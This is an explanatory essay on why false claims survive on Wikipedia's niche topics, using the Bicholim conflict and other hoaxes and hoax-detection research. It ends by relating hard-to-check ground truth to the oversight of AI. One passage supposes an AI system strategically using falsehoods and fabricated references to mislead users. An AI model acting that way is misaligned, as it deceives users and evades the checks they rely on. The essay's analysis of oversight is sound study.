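# How oversight fails in subjects that almost nobody checks

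## What does it take for a false claim to be caught?

How quickly Wikipedia's volunteers correct an error depends partly on its subject. Suppose one person changes Abraham Lincoln's year of birth from 1809 to 1819, and another misdates the treaty that ended a small seventeenth-century border war that perhaps a dozen historians have ever studied. Many readers of the Lincoln article know the right year or own a book that gives it. The new date also conflicts with the rest of his life, since it would put him in the Illinois legislature at fifteen. An ordinary reader knows nothing that would contradict the treaty date, so a student may copy it into an essay without questioning it.

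The border war is a niche topic, meaning a subject on which few people can tell a true claim from a false one, however many people read about it. A niche topic can have an eager audience. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) mentions "Balboa Creole French", a language that a hoaxer invented and assigned to Balboa Island in California. People reportedly came to the island to study the language because of its Wikipedia article, and their reading had not exposed the hoax.

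### The five steps of correction

An error on a public page normally disappears only after five things have happened:

1. Someone reads the claim.
2. That reader can tell that it may be wrong.
3. The reader, or somebody else, checks it. Checking means comparing a claim with its source or with the world, as opposed to judging how it reads.
4. Somebody acts on the result, by changing the text or reporting the problem.
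5. The correction reaches the place where the claim stands.

If any step fails, the false claim goes uncorrected. Together, the steps determine a claim's coverage, which is the probability that someone would have caught and corrected it by now if it were false.

Checking can fail at every step on a niche topic, beginning with reading. Few people browsing Wikipedia will come across what its editors call an orphan, an article that no other article links to. More readers do not help much if none of them has reason to doubt the claim. People usually doubt a claim because it conflicts with something they already believe, and on a niche topic they may have no relevant beliefs. They are left with surface cues such as length, formatting, links, tone and the list of references. Readers can judge these cues without checking the claim, and a careful fabricator can supply all of them, so even a page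 with ten thousand readers may never have been checked.

Even a suspicious reader may find a claim hard to check, because the only source may be a book in a distant library or in a language the reader doesn't know. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. *Deleting existing articles*, a chapter of *Wikipedia: The Missing Manual*, contrasts an article about a high-school teacher with one about a nineteenth-century Portuguese poet. If a quick search finds nothing about the teacher, the editor can safely discard the article. The poet's article is harder to judge, because search engines may not cover newspapers and books from that period. The manual advises making a best guess in such cases, since nobody can prove that something did not exist.

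A reader who doubts a claim must also be willing to act. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, but the person who wrote the claim may object, and a reader who is only fairly sure may leave it alone. Finally, the correction has to reach the places where the claim appears. A historian might refute the treaty date in a journal that no Wikipedia editor reads. Or an editor might fix the article after other websites and books have copied the mistake, and the copies will remain wrong. Wikipedia's guideline on hoaxes, *Do not create hoaxes*, lists reprints of books among the real costs of past fabrications.

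### Wikipedia's layers of review

Wikipedia has several layers of review in addition to passing readers. The layers differ in what the reviewer has to do, including whether they have to open the sources.

Since January 2006, only people with an account have been able to create articles on the English Wikipedia, and since November 2007, new articles have gone into a queue for a first look by a trusted editor, known as a patroller. Kumar and colleagues say patrollers try to determine whether an article is truthful, but under the instructions for Wikipedia's new pages patrol, an article only has to be "not entirely unsuitable for inclusion". Patrollers deal first with personal attacks, copyright violations and vandalism, which includes blatant hoaxes. They may then consider notability, which is whether reliable publications have given a subject enough attention for it to deserve an article.

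Patrollers should also review, or at least spot-check, the listed sources "where accessible". That exception matters most for niche topics, where every reference may be to an out-of-print book and a patroller can follow the instructions without opening any of them. A bot sorts the queue by subject so that patrollers can choose fields they know, but there may be no patroller available who knows about an obscure war. Articles by editors with the "autopatrolled" permission skip the queue, because Wikipedia's software marks them as reviewed on creation. Search engines can list articles in the queue after 90 days even if nobody has reviewed them.

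The patrol instructions do warn that a well-written, perfectly formatted article with many neat references, from an account with few edits, may be the work of someone with a financial interest in the subject. So a patroller can find the same polish reassuring or suspicious, depending on who wrote the article.

Maintenance tags are banners that mark a problem, such as missing sources, a biased tone or a suspected hoax. Any editor can add one, but patrollers are not required to. Most tags require no research. An editor can see that a paragraph lacks footnotes without opening any sources, but will find nothing to tag this way in an article with plenty of footnotes. The lack of a tag is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked the article. Later reviewers also often cannot see what earlier ones examined. During a debate in 2018, one Wikipedia editor suggested a template for recording this,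 which would let anyone who had checked a source sign and date the check beside the reference. Another editor built it within days.

Every article also has a talk page, where editors can question a claim, ask for a source or argue about wording. Nobody has to reply there or open a source before commenting, so a question about an obscure treaty may go unanswered for years. Editors can use the page to link the article to a WikiProject, a group of volunteers interested in some field, which makes it more likely that someone who knows the subject will find it.

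Good-article review is more demanding. An editor, normally a major contributor, nominates the article, and one volunteer who has not contributed significantly to it reviews it. Wikipedia's six good article criteria require the article to be well written, verifiable, broad in coverage, neutral, stable and, if possible, illustrated. The reviewer can fail it immediately if it has a cleanup banner that is clearly still valid. For verifiability, the reviewer can check some requirements on the page itself, such as a reference list and citations in the right places. But the criterion also bars original research, meaning claims that no published source supports, and the reviewer can only assess that by opening the sources.

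Wikipedia's good article reviewing guide tells reviewers to spot-check about 10% of the sources, and at least five. It also warns them not to confuse the appearance of the footnotes with the content of the works cited. But reviewers do not need to know the subject, and if they cannot get the sources, they may ask the nominator for the relevant excerpts. This is sensible when the nominator is honest, but it lets a nominator who made up a claim also supply the evidence for it.

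A reviewer who checks only a few sources can also easily miss an isolated error. Suppose an article has 40 sources, and the reviewer opens five at random and recognises any bad one. If one source fails to support the text, the reviewer has a 12.5% chance of finding it. If eight fail, the chance of finding at least one is about 69%. Spot-checks are therefore much better at exposing an article with many bad sources than at finding one wrong date. They also protect only the articles whose reviewers carry them out, and an article on an invented war, the Bicholim conflict, held good-article status for about five years.

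Wikipedia awards its highest quality mark through featured-article review. Several reviewers comment in public, at least one reviewer must examine the sources, and coordinators decide whether to promote the article. Much of the source review assesses the reference list. *Guidance on source reviewing at FAC* treats the publisher as the key factor in reliability, and has reviewers ask whether the sources are the best available and reasonably up to date. An expert in the subject can answer these questions more easily, but even an expert can often answer them without comparing the article with the works it cites.

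That comparison is a separate task that reviewers do not always have to do. According to *Featured article candidates/Featured quality source review RfC* (2018), a proposal that Wikipedia editors debated but did not adopt, spot-checks were compulsory only for first-time nominators and people returning after several years away. One reviewer wrote in notes posted on Wikipedia that they usually checked a nominator's first or second candidate and trusted the rest, with the remark "spotchecks not carried out". Wikipedia's featured article checklist recommends skimming the sources to see whether they mention the facts, but it is an informal essay and is not binding.

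The 2018 proposal would have moved source review ahead of all other comments. Its supporters pointed to nominations in which reviewers had worked on the prose before anyone found trouble in the sources. An article on Bentworth, an English village, had six supporters before another reviewer opposed it over its sources. Several opponents replied that Wikipedia had too few source reviewers to run a separate process. One added that articles with online sources would pass quickly while articles based on print would wait, and questioned whether every article needed the check. This opponent saw little point in checking an editor's sources for an article on Cheddar if that editor's sources had held up for Cheshire cheese, mozzarella and Wensleydale. Skipping the check is a reasonable way to save reviewers' time, provided that somebody did check the sources for the earlier articles.

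Wikipedia editors can use featured article review to reassess an old featured article against current standards and revoke its featured status, but someone must first raise a problem on the article's talk page.

The last layer is the deletion discussion. An editor nominates an article for removal, others debate it for about seven days, and, under Wikipedia's guide to deletion, an experienced editor then decides whether there is a consensus. The nominator should first search for sources with several kinds of search engine. Editors at this stage consider whether reliable sources support the article at all, rather than whether it meets a standard of presentation, and once someone challenges a claim, the burden of proof falls on its author.

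Under Wikipedia's guideline on hoaxes, editors should tag a suspected hoax and list it for a deletion discussion, reserving immediate deletion for blatant cases. One or two investigators are usually too few, because groups of editors have in the past mistaken real but obscure subjects for inventions. Reviewers of a niche topic can therefore err either by keeping a false article or by deleting a true one. The discussion may be thorough, but it begins only after somebody becomes suspicious. Apart from patrol, the other layers of the system also depend on a volunteer to start them.

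### Hoaxes, honest errors and AI inventions

A hoax is a deliberate fabrication that its author presents as fact. An honest error is a false claim made by mistake, such as by miscopying a date or trusting a bad book. An AI invention is a false claim that an AI system generates without anyone intending to fabricate it. These systems are mainly language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce more. They can produce a fabricated reference, which cites a nonexistent work with a plausible author, journal and page range.

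Kumar and colleagues sort false information by the state of mind behind it. Misinformation comes from people who believe what they pass on, and disinformation from people who mean to deceive. Their third category is "bullshit", talk meant mainly to create an impression of the speaker. Falsehoods invented by AI fit this scheme poorly, because it is often unclear whether the system has such beliefs or purposes. An AI system that used falsehoods strategically to mislead its users would be closer to a hoaxer.

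To measure how long mistakes last, researchers must first know which claims are mistaken, and on an obscure subject even specialists may disagree. Exposed hoaxes are useful evidence about other kinds of false claim because they are certainly, or almost certainly, false. Wikipedia also records the time of each change to a page and the account or internet address behind it. Researchers can therefore establish when a hoax appeared, which accounts edited it and when somebody flagged it, but not who read it. Few other places where people publish false claims keep so full a record.

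The comparison between hoaxes and honest mistakes is weakest where intention matters. A hoaxer can study the review process and prepare for it with invented references and circumstantial detail, whereas someone who has made an honest mistake has no reason to hide it and may help correct it. This would make hoaxes harder to catch than ordinary errors. In other ways hoaxes should be easier to catch. A determined search for a wholly imaginary war should arouse suspicion because no archive contains any trace of it, while a wrong date for a real war is surrounded by true statements and genuine sources. AI inventions can look as polished as hoaxes, since a language model can produce fluent prose and tidy footnotes whether or not the content is true, but they take none of a hoaxer's effort and can appear in any number.

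The hoaxes on record are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that somebody found. Many others probably remain undiscovered, according to Wikipedia's guideline on hoaxes. Most of the systematic evidence concerns hoax articles, whose whole subject is fictitious, rather than hoax facts, which are false statements about real things. A well-known hoax fact was the claim that people had suspected the American journalist John Seigenthaler of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. Kumar and colleagues explain that hoax facts are harder to collect because Wikipedia offers no way to mark a single fact in a mostly correct article as false. Honest errors and AI inventions are also often false statements about real things.

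### Ground truth and the oversight of AI

Ground truth is the correct answer against which someone can check a claim. For Lincoln's birth, it is easy to find. For the treaty, finding it may take a specialist a week in an archive, and for some questions no surviving record settles the matter. Oversight of AI means that people examine what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. The same five steps apply, with two differences. Any number of people can see a Wikipedia article and object to it, but an AI system often gives its answer to a single user, who may be the only person able to doubt it. And a user who spots the mistake corrects only that answer, so the system may give the same wrong date to the next person who asks. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. To test such a method, researchers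 need questions whose answers they already know, and on niche topics those answers take a lot of work to establish.

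## How did an invented war pass review and last five years?

The Wikipedia article on the Bicholim conflict described an invented war of 1640–41 between the Portuguese colony of Goa, on India's west coast, and the Maratha Empire, a Hindu power that later ruled much of the subcontinent. An account named A-b-a-a-a-a-a-a-b-a created the article on 4 July 2007, according to *An article is a construct* (2013), an opinion piece in the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. It grew to about 4,500 words, and in October 2007 a reviewer gave it "good article" status.

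The opinion piece wrongly dates the end of the hoax to 28 January 2013. Kolbe (2013), in *Hoaxes draw media attention; Sue Gardner's op-ed; Women of Wikipedia*, dates the article's nomination for deletion and its deletion to 29 December 2012, and the press had the story by New Year's Day. The article therefore stood for almost five and a half years. Kumar and colleagues mention it as an extreme case, so its long life is weak evidence about the average hoax. The case is useful because several people examined the article in public and left a record of what they noticed.

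### The article and its sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a copy of the deleted text in *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Bicholim conflict*. In the story, talks between the two powers fail early in 1640. Maratha cavalry cross the border after a false tip about Portuguese troops, and the armies manoeuvre for months around small towns in northern Goa. They fight street by street over a village called Vathadeo, where residents riot against a Portuguese curfew. The Maratha garrison runs short of food and surrenders in January 1641. Shivaji, the founder of the Maratha Empire, then negotiates a treaty in person, and both sides accept the border they started with.

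Much of the setting was real, including the Goa Inquisition, the Dutch war against Portugal and Shivaji himself. The hoaxer also supplied reasons why a reader might find no other trace of the war. He or she wrote that historians did not call it a war, because neither side had declared one, that Portuguese and Marathi histories had never described the casualties in one of its heaviest battles, and that novelists and film-makers had mostly ignored it because it was short and did little damage. The hoaxer also made two of the supposed historians disagree over whether the Hindus of Bicholim were loyal to their Portuguese-appointed governor.

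When the article was deleted, it had 151 citations, which pointed to 17 numbered notes. Of the citations, 101 were to a single book, *Bharatiya Struggles (1000 AD – 1700 AD)* by Srinivasan Vasantakulan, 27 were to *Mistrust between states* by Mark Thompson, and 14 were to *Roots of conflict in Portuguese Goa* by David D'Souza. These three books account for 94% of the citations, and Kolbe reports that the key sources were made up. Most of the other nine citations were to real works, such as a Victorian history of the Inquisition.

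A long list of references impresses readers. American college students judging Wikipedia articles paid much more attention to the number of references than to their quality, regardless of how much they knew about the subject, according to a research summary in The Signpost's *Wikipedia hoaxes draw media attention* (2013).

A careful reader could still have noticed problems in the article itself. The Portuguese attack the town of Ibrampur in August 1640, and after more than a week of fighting and stalemate they receive permission to use artillery "in early July". Judging by its title, the main source is a survey of seven centuries, yet it apparently recorded Maratha soldiers going from house to house in one village. Its author is Srinivasan Vasantakulan in the notes but Vasantakulan Srinivasan in the text.

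Spotting other mistakes required some knowledge of history. The hoaxer had the Portuguese set up a trading port at Goa in 1498, but Vasco da Gama landed near Calicut that year, and Portugal took Goa in 1510. The text also refers to the Novas Conquistas, or "New Conquests", the land that Portugal added to Goa in the eighteenth century, which includes Bicholim. A specialist would have seen at once that Bicholim could not have had a Portuguese governor in 1640, because Portugal did not yet hold it. A general reader might have corrected 1498 to 1510 and moved on, since articles about real events contain similar errors.

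### The good-article review

One volunteer reviewed the article in October 2007 and passed it within five days. The reviewer asked for changes, but an author could make all of them without real evidence that the war had happened.

| Request | What it concerned | How to meet it without a real source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | Wording | Rewrite the sentences |
| Add links | Connections to other Wikipedia articles | Link to real towns, people and events |
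| Explain the war between the Dutch and the Portuguese | Background that was true | Write a sentence from general knowledge and attach any plausible book |
| Supply a missing reference | Whether a statement had a footnote | Cite one of the invented books again |
| Add ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books | The identity of the sources | Type thirteen digits |

The requests for better grammar and more links had nothing to do with whether the war happened. The sentence about the Dutch did concern a fact, but it was about a real war, and a hoaxer could look it up as easily as anyone. In the surviving text, its footnote cites a history of the Inquisition, an odd source for the causes of a Dutch naval campaign. The reviewer could have noticed this from the title alone.

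The reviewer's request for the missing reference came closer to testing whether the article was true, since an honest author would have needed a book to answer it. But the reviewer asked only for a footnote to be there. The Signpost points out that Wikipedia's editors often remove or tag statements that have no source. The same piece describes false claims that cite offline books as the hardest to catch, because editors who do not know the subject almost never look the books up. By asking for a footnote, the reviewer made a false statement less likely to be challenged.

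Checking the ISBNs was the reviewer's best chance to catch the hoax. The reviewer asked for them but evidently did not look them up. Wikipedia links each ISBN to a page of library catalogues and booksellers, so even a reviewer who knows nothing about Goa can check in a minute or two whether a book exists.

Good-article reviewers usually work on subjects they don't know, and they rarely examined the sources, according to the Signpost piece, which calls the task tedious. It would therefore be unfair to blame one careless volunteer. Kolbe's report also covers Legolas2186, an editor who wrote close to 100 good articles, largely about pop music to judge by the Signpost's account of his work on Madonna. Other editors later found that he had falsified or invented quotations and sources, so reviewers had evidently missed fabrication on popular subjects too.

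After discussing the problem, Wikipedia's editors revised the reviewing guideline, and they now ask reviewers for five spot-checks. The Bicholim article cited seven sources, three of which were invented books, so five spot-checks would have included at least one invented book. Searching for that book in a library catalogue would have raised suspicion, but an excerpt supplied by the nominator could also have been invented.

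### The featured-article nomination

The article's probable creator then nominated it for featured status, according to HuffPost's *Wikipedia Hoax 'Bicholim Conflict' Deleted From Site*. The nomination failed because the article relied too heavily on "a few weak sources".

The reviewers' objection to the sources was correct. Two thirds of the citations in the final text go to one book, and a careful reviewer might object to this even if the book were excellent. But the reviewers treated the sources as poor evidence for a real war, and nobody appears to have asked whether the books existed. Looking for better sources would have been revealing, because there were none to find. The nominator did not have to look for any. The account stopped editing, and the article stayed as it was and kept its good-article mark.

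One editor, commenting on the Signpost piece in 2013, called the featured-article discussion brief and the hoax "transparent and easily detectable". The editor believed that the basic checks for "Did you know", a section of Wikipedia's main page for facts from new articles, would have exposed it at once. The editor advised distrusting any article whose main references cannot be verified online and whose content is not corroborated elsewhere.

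This is sensible advice, though easier to give in hindsight. The "Did you know" section had carried a hoax, the Baldock Beer Disaster, in November 2005, and that article stayed up until June 2007. The rule would also cast suspicion on genuine subjects documented only in print, like the Portuguese poet in *The Missing Manual*, so it is a better reason to look further than to delete.

### The reader who doubted the date

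In the article, Shivaji led the Maratha forces and settled a treaty with the Portuguese governor. In August 2011, almost four years after the review, a reader noticed that Shivaji (whose birth is usually dated to 1630) would have been about ten years old during the war.

The reader had found this serious contradiction without access to any of the cited books. The reader concluded that the date was wrong and proposed moving the war to 1660–61, but did not question in the comment whether the war had happened.

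The proposal was reasonable given what the reader knew. Wrong dates are more common on Wikipedia than invented wars, so a wrong date was the more likely explanation for a boy general, especially in an article with a quality mark and a full set of references. The proposed date also fit the real history better. *Count Ericeira's Letter of 1741*, by Staněk and Wanner, puts the start of the wars between the Portuguese and the Marathas in the 1660s. If anyone had adopted the new date, Shivaji would have been about thirty, and the hoax would have lost the clearest sign that something was wrong.

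One reader knew enough about Shivaji to find an error, but discovering how large the error was took a different kind of check. Nobody corrected the date, and the final text still has the war in 1640 with Shivaji in command. To change the date properly, an editor would have had to check the sources, and a search for the Thompson or Vasantakulan book could have ended the hoax sixteen months earlier.

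### How ShelfSkewed exposed the hoax

Kolbe reports that the editor who uncovered the hoax, under the username ShelfSkewed, was working through a maintenance category for articles with invalid ISBNs, not investigating Goan history. The news agency UPI (2013) wrote that the editor decided "arbitrarily" to look at the article's sources, but Kolbe's account is more specific and fits the evidence in the text.

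The last digit of a thirteen-digit ISBN is a check digit, which guards against typing mistakes. If the digits of a valid ISBN are multiplied alternately by 1 and by 3, the results add up to a multiple of 10. The number given for D'Souza's book, 978-2-35427-888-2, produces 137, so it fails. The numbers for the Thompson and Vasantakulan books both produce 110 and pass. D'Souza's invalid number probably brought ShelfSkewed to the page.

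Someone who knew how ISBNs work could have found more problems. The digits after 978 show the publisher's country or language area. Thompson's book supposedly came from Oxford University Press in London, but its ISBN is in the German-language range. The ISBN for Vasantakulan's book, from the publisher Voice of India, is in Sweden's range. D'Souza's book was dated 1961, several years before publishers began using ISBNs, although a later reprint could have had one.

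ShelfSkewed then looked for the books and found no trace of Thompson's in WorldCat (a combined catalogue of libraries around the world), at Oxford University Press, or with the second-hand booksellers Alibris and ABE. *DON'T RE-LIE ON WIKIPEDIA* (Durai, 2013) quotes the resulting deletion nomination, which calls the article "a clever and elaborate hoax". Wikipedia removed the article the same day instead of after the usual week.

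Failing to find the book was stronger evidence than failing to find the war would have been. A border skirmish of 1640 could easily have left no trace online, but a book that a large academic press published in London in 1996 should appear in a library catalogue, on the publisher's website or in a second-hand shop. Any patient person could have done ShelfSkewed's search, whereas only a few historians could have said whether the war happened.

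The reviewer's request for ISBNs seems to have helped expose the hoax, though only by accident and five years later. The hoaxer presumably provided the numbers because of that request, and one of them failed a test that takes no judgement.

The newspapers that reported the exposure were not much more careful with sources. Kevin Morris, who broke the story in the online newspaper the Daily Dot, wrote that the war's peace treaty later helped establish Goa as an independent Indian state. UPI and Durai repeated versions of this. In the surviving text, the treaty helps Portugal keep Goa until 1961, when Goa becomes part of India.

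### Where the five steps failed

The hoax survived even though people visited the page regularly. According to Kolbe, it received between 150 and 250 views a month in 2012, and an editor who commented on his report said it had received at least 120 every month since January 2008. That makes at least 7,000 views in five years, though some will have been repeat visits or people who left after a sentence.

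Most of these readers probably failed at the second step, because they knew nothing that conflicted with the story. The reader of 2011 got past it, and the featured-article reviewers did too, to a limited extent. But they doubted only a date and the strength of the sources, and neither doubt led them to suspect a hoax.

Checking the sources was the most important step, but there is no sign that anybody looked for the three main books before December 2012. Everyone who assessed the article relied on its text or on what they already knew. This was also the easiest failure to avoid, since anyone could have searched a catalogue without having the books or knowing anything about India.

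When people noticed a problem, little came of it. The featured-article reviewers refused to give the article featured status but left its lower rating in place. Nobody acted on the comment about Shivaji's age. At some point an editor attached a "page needed" tag to the Vasantakulan note, which supported 101 citations without page numbers, and the tag was still there when Wikipedia deleted the article. The account that had written the article was gone, and no other editor could honestly have supplied a page number because the book did not exist.

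The correction reached Wikipedia within a day but did not reach the copies. Kolbe reports that dozens of websites still carried the article after its deletion, and Barnes & Noble was selling books that included it. The Russian bookseller Books.ru listed a volume that described the war as fact under the slogan "High Quality Content by WIKIPEDIA articles!" The volume had its own ISBN, which passes the check-digit test.

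## How long do hoaxes last, and what lets them last?

Most hoaxes that editors catch on Wikipedia disappear much faster than the Bicholim conflict did. Kumar and colleagues found 21,218 articles on the English Wikipedia that had gone through patrol, been tagged as hoaxes and been deleted after a discussion. Patrol began four months after the Bicholim article appeared, so the data seem to leave out that hoax and others as old.

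### Survival times

Kumar and colleagues measure a hoax's survival time from when a patroller checks the article to when an editor flags it. This is usually close to the hoax's total time on the site, because patrollers check 95% of new articles within a day and editors delete 88% of flagged hoaxes within a day of flagging them.

Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, but flagging then slowed sharply. They had flagged 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month. About 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year.

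About 8% of the hoaxes survived their first day. Those that did had a 90% chance of lasting at least another day, a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year, and their odds kept improving the longer they lasted. These figures imply that about 1.4% of the hoaxes, or some 300 articles, lasted over a year.

Part of the explanation is that editors catch crude hoaxes first, so the ones left over were harder to spot from the start. Scrutiny also falls after patrol, since nobody has to look at the article again. The survival figures alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

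The main limit of the data is that they exclude undiscovered hoaxes. If even 1,000 more hoaxes have lasted over a year without anyone noticing, the share lasting that long would rise from about 1% to between 5% and 6%. Hoaxes created shortly before the study are also a problem, because they had not had time to last long.

Some falsehoods come to light only because their authors confess. infoDOCKET's *The Signpost Asks, "How Many More Hoaxes Will Wikipedia Find?"* (2014) reproduces a report on a false claim that two college students had added to an article. The claim stood for over five years, and many people noticed it without suspecting it was false. One of the students, EJ Dickson, revealed the hoax after becoming a journalist. Kumar and colleagues' data would not have included it, because it was a false claim in a real article.

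### Do more readers mean faster detection?

If every view of a hoax had the same small chance of exposing it, doubling the traffic would halve the expected survival time. Kumar and colleagues had the data to test this on 1,175 hoaxes that had lasted at least a week. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be exposed sooner, but the tendency was weak. The correlation between daily views and survival time was −0.23, on a scale where −1 would mean that the more viewed of two hoaxes was always exposed first.

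Twenty-four hoaxes survived more than 10,000 views, and 375 survived more than 1,000. If one view in a thousand had led to exposure, a hoax would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 views, so the true rate of exposure per view must have been far lower for these articles. The counts include visits by automated programs. Kumar and colleagues subtracted a fixed number of these visits per day and still found that longer-lived hoaxes had more total views, but this adds little because any page collects more views the longer it stays up.

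Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted a week were viewed about as often as genuine articles created on the same days, with a median of 3 views a day compared with 3.5. Most Wikipedia articles have few readers, so a hoax with 3 views a day does not stand out. However, 1% of these hoaxes drew 100 or more views a day.

### What successful hoaxes look like

Kumar and colleagues compared four groups of Wikipedia articles to find out which hoaxes succeed. The first group was 301 successful hoaxes, defined as those that passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. The second was failed hoaxes, which editors flagged and deleted during patrol. The other two were genuine articles that nobody had ever flagged and genuine articles that an editor had flagged by mistake. The researchers matched each successful hoax with an article from each of the other groups created on the same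 date, so that changes in editing practices on Wikipedia over the years would not distort the comparison.

| | Genuine, never flagged | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes | Genuine, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 | 81 |
| Average share of plain text | 58% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
| Median number of links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Median links per 100 words | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
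| Name already appeared in another article | about 60% | 40% | 20% | about 60% |
| Creator's account less than an hour old | about 3% | 25% | 60% | 25% |

The share of plain text is the proportion of an article's source made up of ordinary words rather than code for links, footnotes, images and information boxes. A typical failed hoax was bare prose. Successful hoaxes had almost as many links as genuine articles, but spread over nearly twice as much text.

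The finding about length may depend on which hoaxes researchers study. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) compared 190 hoaxes from a public list kept by Wikipedia's editors with all the genuine articles created on the same day as each hoax. Most of the hoaxes were about as long as the genuine articles or slightly shorter, and a few were much longer. As Kumar and colleagues also found, the hoaxes contained more plain text and fewer links to outside websites.

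Readers can't see every difference between a hoax and a real article on the page itself. An article about a real town usually links to a river, a district and a railway line whose own articles link to one another. Kumar and colleagues found that the pages successful hoaxes linked to were less tightly connected than those linked from real articles. A hoaxer can easily add a dozen links, but choosing the ones a real subject would have is harder.

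Earlier mentions are another clue, because other articles often name a real subject before anyone writes its page. Kumar and colleagues searched Wikipedia's past versions for each title. The method is crude, since a search for the newspaper *The Times* also finds the Bob Dylan song "The Times They Are a-Changin'". But the same kind of error occurred in every group, so the comparison is still useful.

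Successful hoaxes were twice as likely as failed ones to have been mentioned in another article before their own was created, and hoaxers had probably planted some of these mentions. Among articles with an earlier mention, 24% of successful hoaxes had received their first one within the hour before the article was created, compared with fewer than 5% of genuine articles. These hoaxes made up about one in ten of all successful hoaxes. People who had not logged in wrote 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these people were the hoaxers, who had logged out to hide the connection. An editor who looked for support in other articles would then have found a mention the hoaxer had planted.

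To count as successful in this comparison, a hoax needed five views a day, while the median hoax that lasted a week had only three. The 301 successful hoaxes therefore all had an audience. This limits what the comparison can explain, because long-lived hoaxes that hardly anyone read may be quite different.

### Real articles that editors took for hoaxes

Editors deleted 21,218 articles flagged as hoaxes and cleared another 960 after discussion, so about 4% of the flags were mistaken. The true figure could be higher, because every deletion counts as correct in the data. If editors mistakenly deleted an article about a real but obscure poet, it would still count as a hoax.

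The wrongly flagged articles looked less like normal Wikipedia pages than successful hoaxes did. They had more plain text and only a quarter as many links as other genuine articles, though they were nearly the same length. A quarter of their creators had registered within the previous hour. Kumar and colleagues suggest that inexperienced writers did not know Wikipedia's conventions, and that patrollers became suspicious of odd-looking pages by new authors. A mistaken flag may also discourage a newcomer from contributing again.

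Evidence that could have cleared these articles was often available. Before these articles were created, other Wikipedia pages had mentioned their subjects about as often as they had mentioned the subjects of other genuine articles. A patroller could have searched Wikipedia for the name and checked when each mention first appeared, but this takes longer than noticing that a page has no links.

### People and a classifier judge the same articles

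A hoax may last because it is convincing or because it happened to get a lax patroller, and we can't tell which from survival times alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which all the articles got the same kind of scrutiny. They arranged 64 successful hoaxes and 64 genuine articles into 320 pairs, each with one hoax. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read both articles and tried to pick the hoax without searching the web. Ten people judged each pair. One pair in every three was an easy test with an article about a country, and workers who got it wrong received no pay.

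The workers identified the hoax in 66% of the pairs, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links, although the hoaxes were on average longer than the genuine articles. The hoaxes that fooled the most people were about 2.7 times as long as the ones that were easiest to spot.

How often people spotted a hoax also depended on the article. Almost nobody fell for "Mama Mo Yeah" or "Burger King Stunners", but only a third of judgements correctly identified "TV5 (Malaysia)" as the hoax. People also mistook true articles for hoaxes. When a hoax was paired with the article on DXMM, a real radio station in the Philippines, they picked out the hoax only 31% of the time. The version of the DXMM article they saw was very short, had no links and was clumsily written.

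The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It used the article's appearance, the connections among the pages the article linked to, earlier mentions of its title and its creator's history on Wikipedia. It had no outside information and did not check any claims. It was right on 86% of the same pairs.

When the researchers restricted the classifier to appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%, no better than guessing, because they had chosen the 64 genuine articles to match the hoaxes in length, links and markup. Outside this test, appearance often helps to identify hoaxes, since most failed ones are bare prose. But once a hoaxer has copied the look of a genuine article, checkers need other evidence. The workers beat the appearance-only classifier because they could understand the text and notice an unlikely festival or film.

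Kumar and colleagues then ran a classifier over Wikipedia's revision history to look for hoaxes that were still online. It flagged an article on "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had survived for 6 years and 11 months. An editor confirmed that the article was a hoax and deleted it.

### Two hoaxes that hardly anyone read

The Wikipedia article on Mustelodon, an invented fossil mammal, appeared in November 2005 and lasted 14 years and 9 months. *The longest-running hoax*, an opinion piece by Enwebb in the Signpost, describes how a member of Wikipedia's palaeontology group became suspicious in August 2020. The Mustelodon article had no references and placed the fossil's discovery at Lago Nandarajo, "near the northern border of Panama". No such lake exists, and Panama has the Caribbean Sea to its north.

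In September 2008, an editor proposed deleting the Mustelodon article because it gave no references and a search of scientific journals had turned up no evidence of the animal. Another editor removed the proposal without giving a reason, and the article stayed up for almost twelve more years. A single unexplained objection was enough to undo the work of someone who had checked the claim and acted on the result. Even in 2020, an editor challenged the first request to remove the article as a blatant hoax, and it took a deletion discussion to settle the matter.

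The article had also spread to the Catalan, Spanish, Dutch and Serbian editions of Wikipedia. Someone correctly warned in a note on the Serbian page that the scientific literature contained no data on the animal and that everything on the page came from the English article. The warning evidently did not reach anyone who would act on it at the English Wikipedia.

Mustelodon drew only a couple of views a day, too few to count as successful under Kumar and colleagues' definition, but they added up to roughly 10,000 over its life. Enwebb called it the longest-lived documented hoax on Wikipedia, outlasting by four months an invented television show that editors had found in the same month.

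An older hoax has since turned up. In February 2026 a Wikipedia editor nominated for deletion the biography of Jacob Isaacson, an American composer who had supposedly invented a system of musical notation called Colortone. The article was 17 years and 238 days old. According to the editor's account, *seventeen year wikipedia hoax* (2026), it got less than one human view a day, and no other article linked to it.

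The editor searched Google, Google Scholar and the Internet Archive and found only a festival programme from July 2008, which advertised a performance of Isaacson's last work. Isaacson could still have been a real but extremely obscure composer. The account that created the article had edited only one other, about the British band Pram, and one of the band's members, Matt Eaton, was also one of the two performers in the programme. The editor wrote to the band, and Eaton replied within the hour, admitting that he had invented Isaacson for the performance, which was partly about misinformation.

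The editor believes such an article would not survive an hour today. That may be true of a biography without reliable sources, but the Bicholim hoaxer supplied plenty of citations. The same editor also says that tens of thousands of unsourced articles more than ten years old remain on Wikipedia, though most are probably genuine pages that need attention.

### Experiments with planted errors

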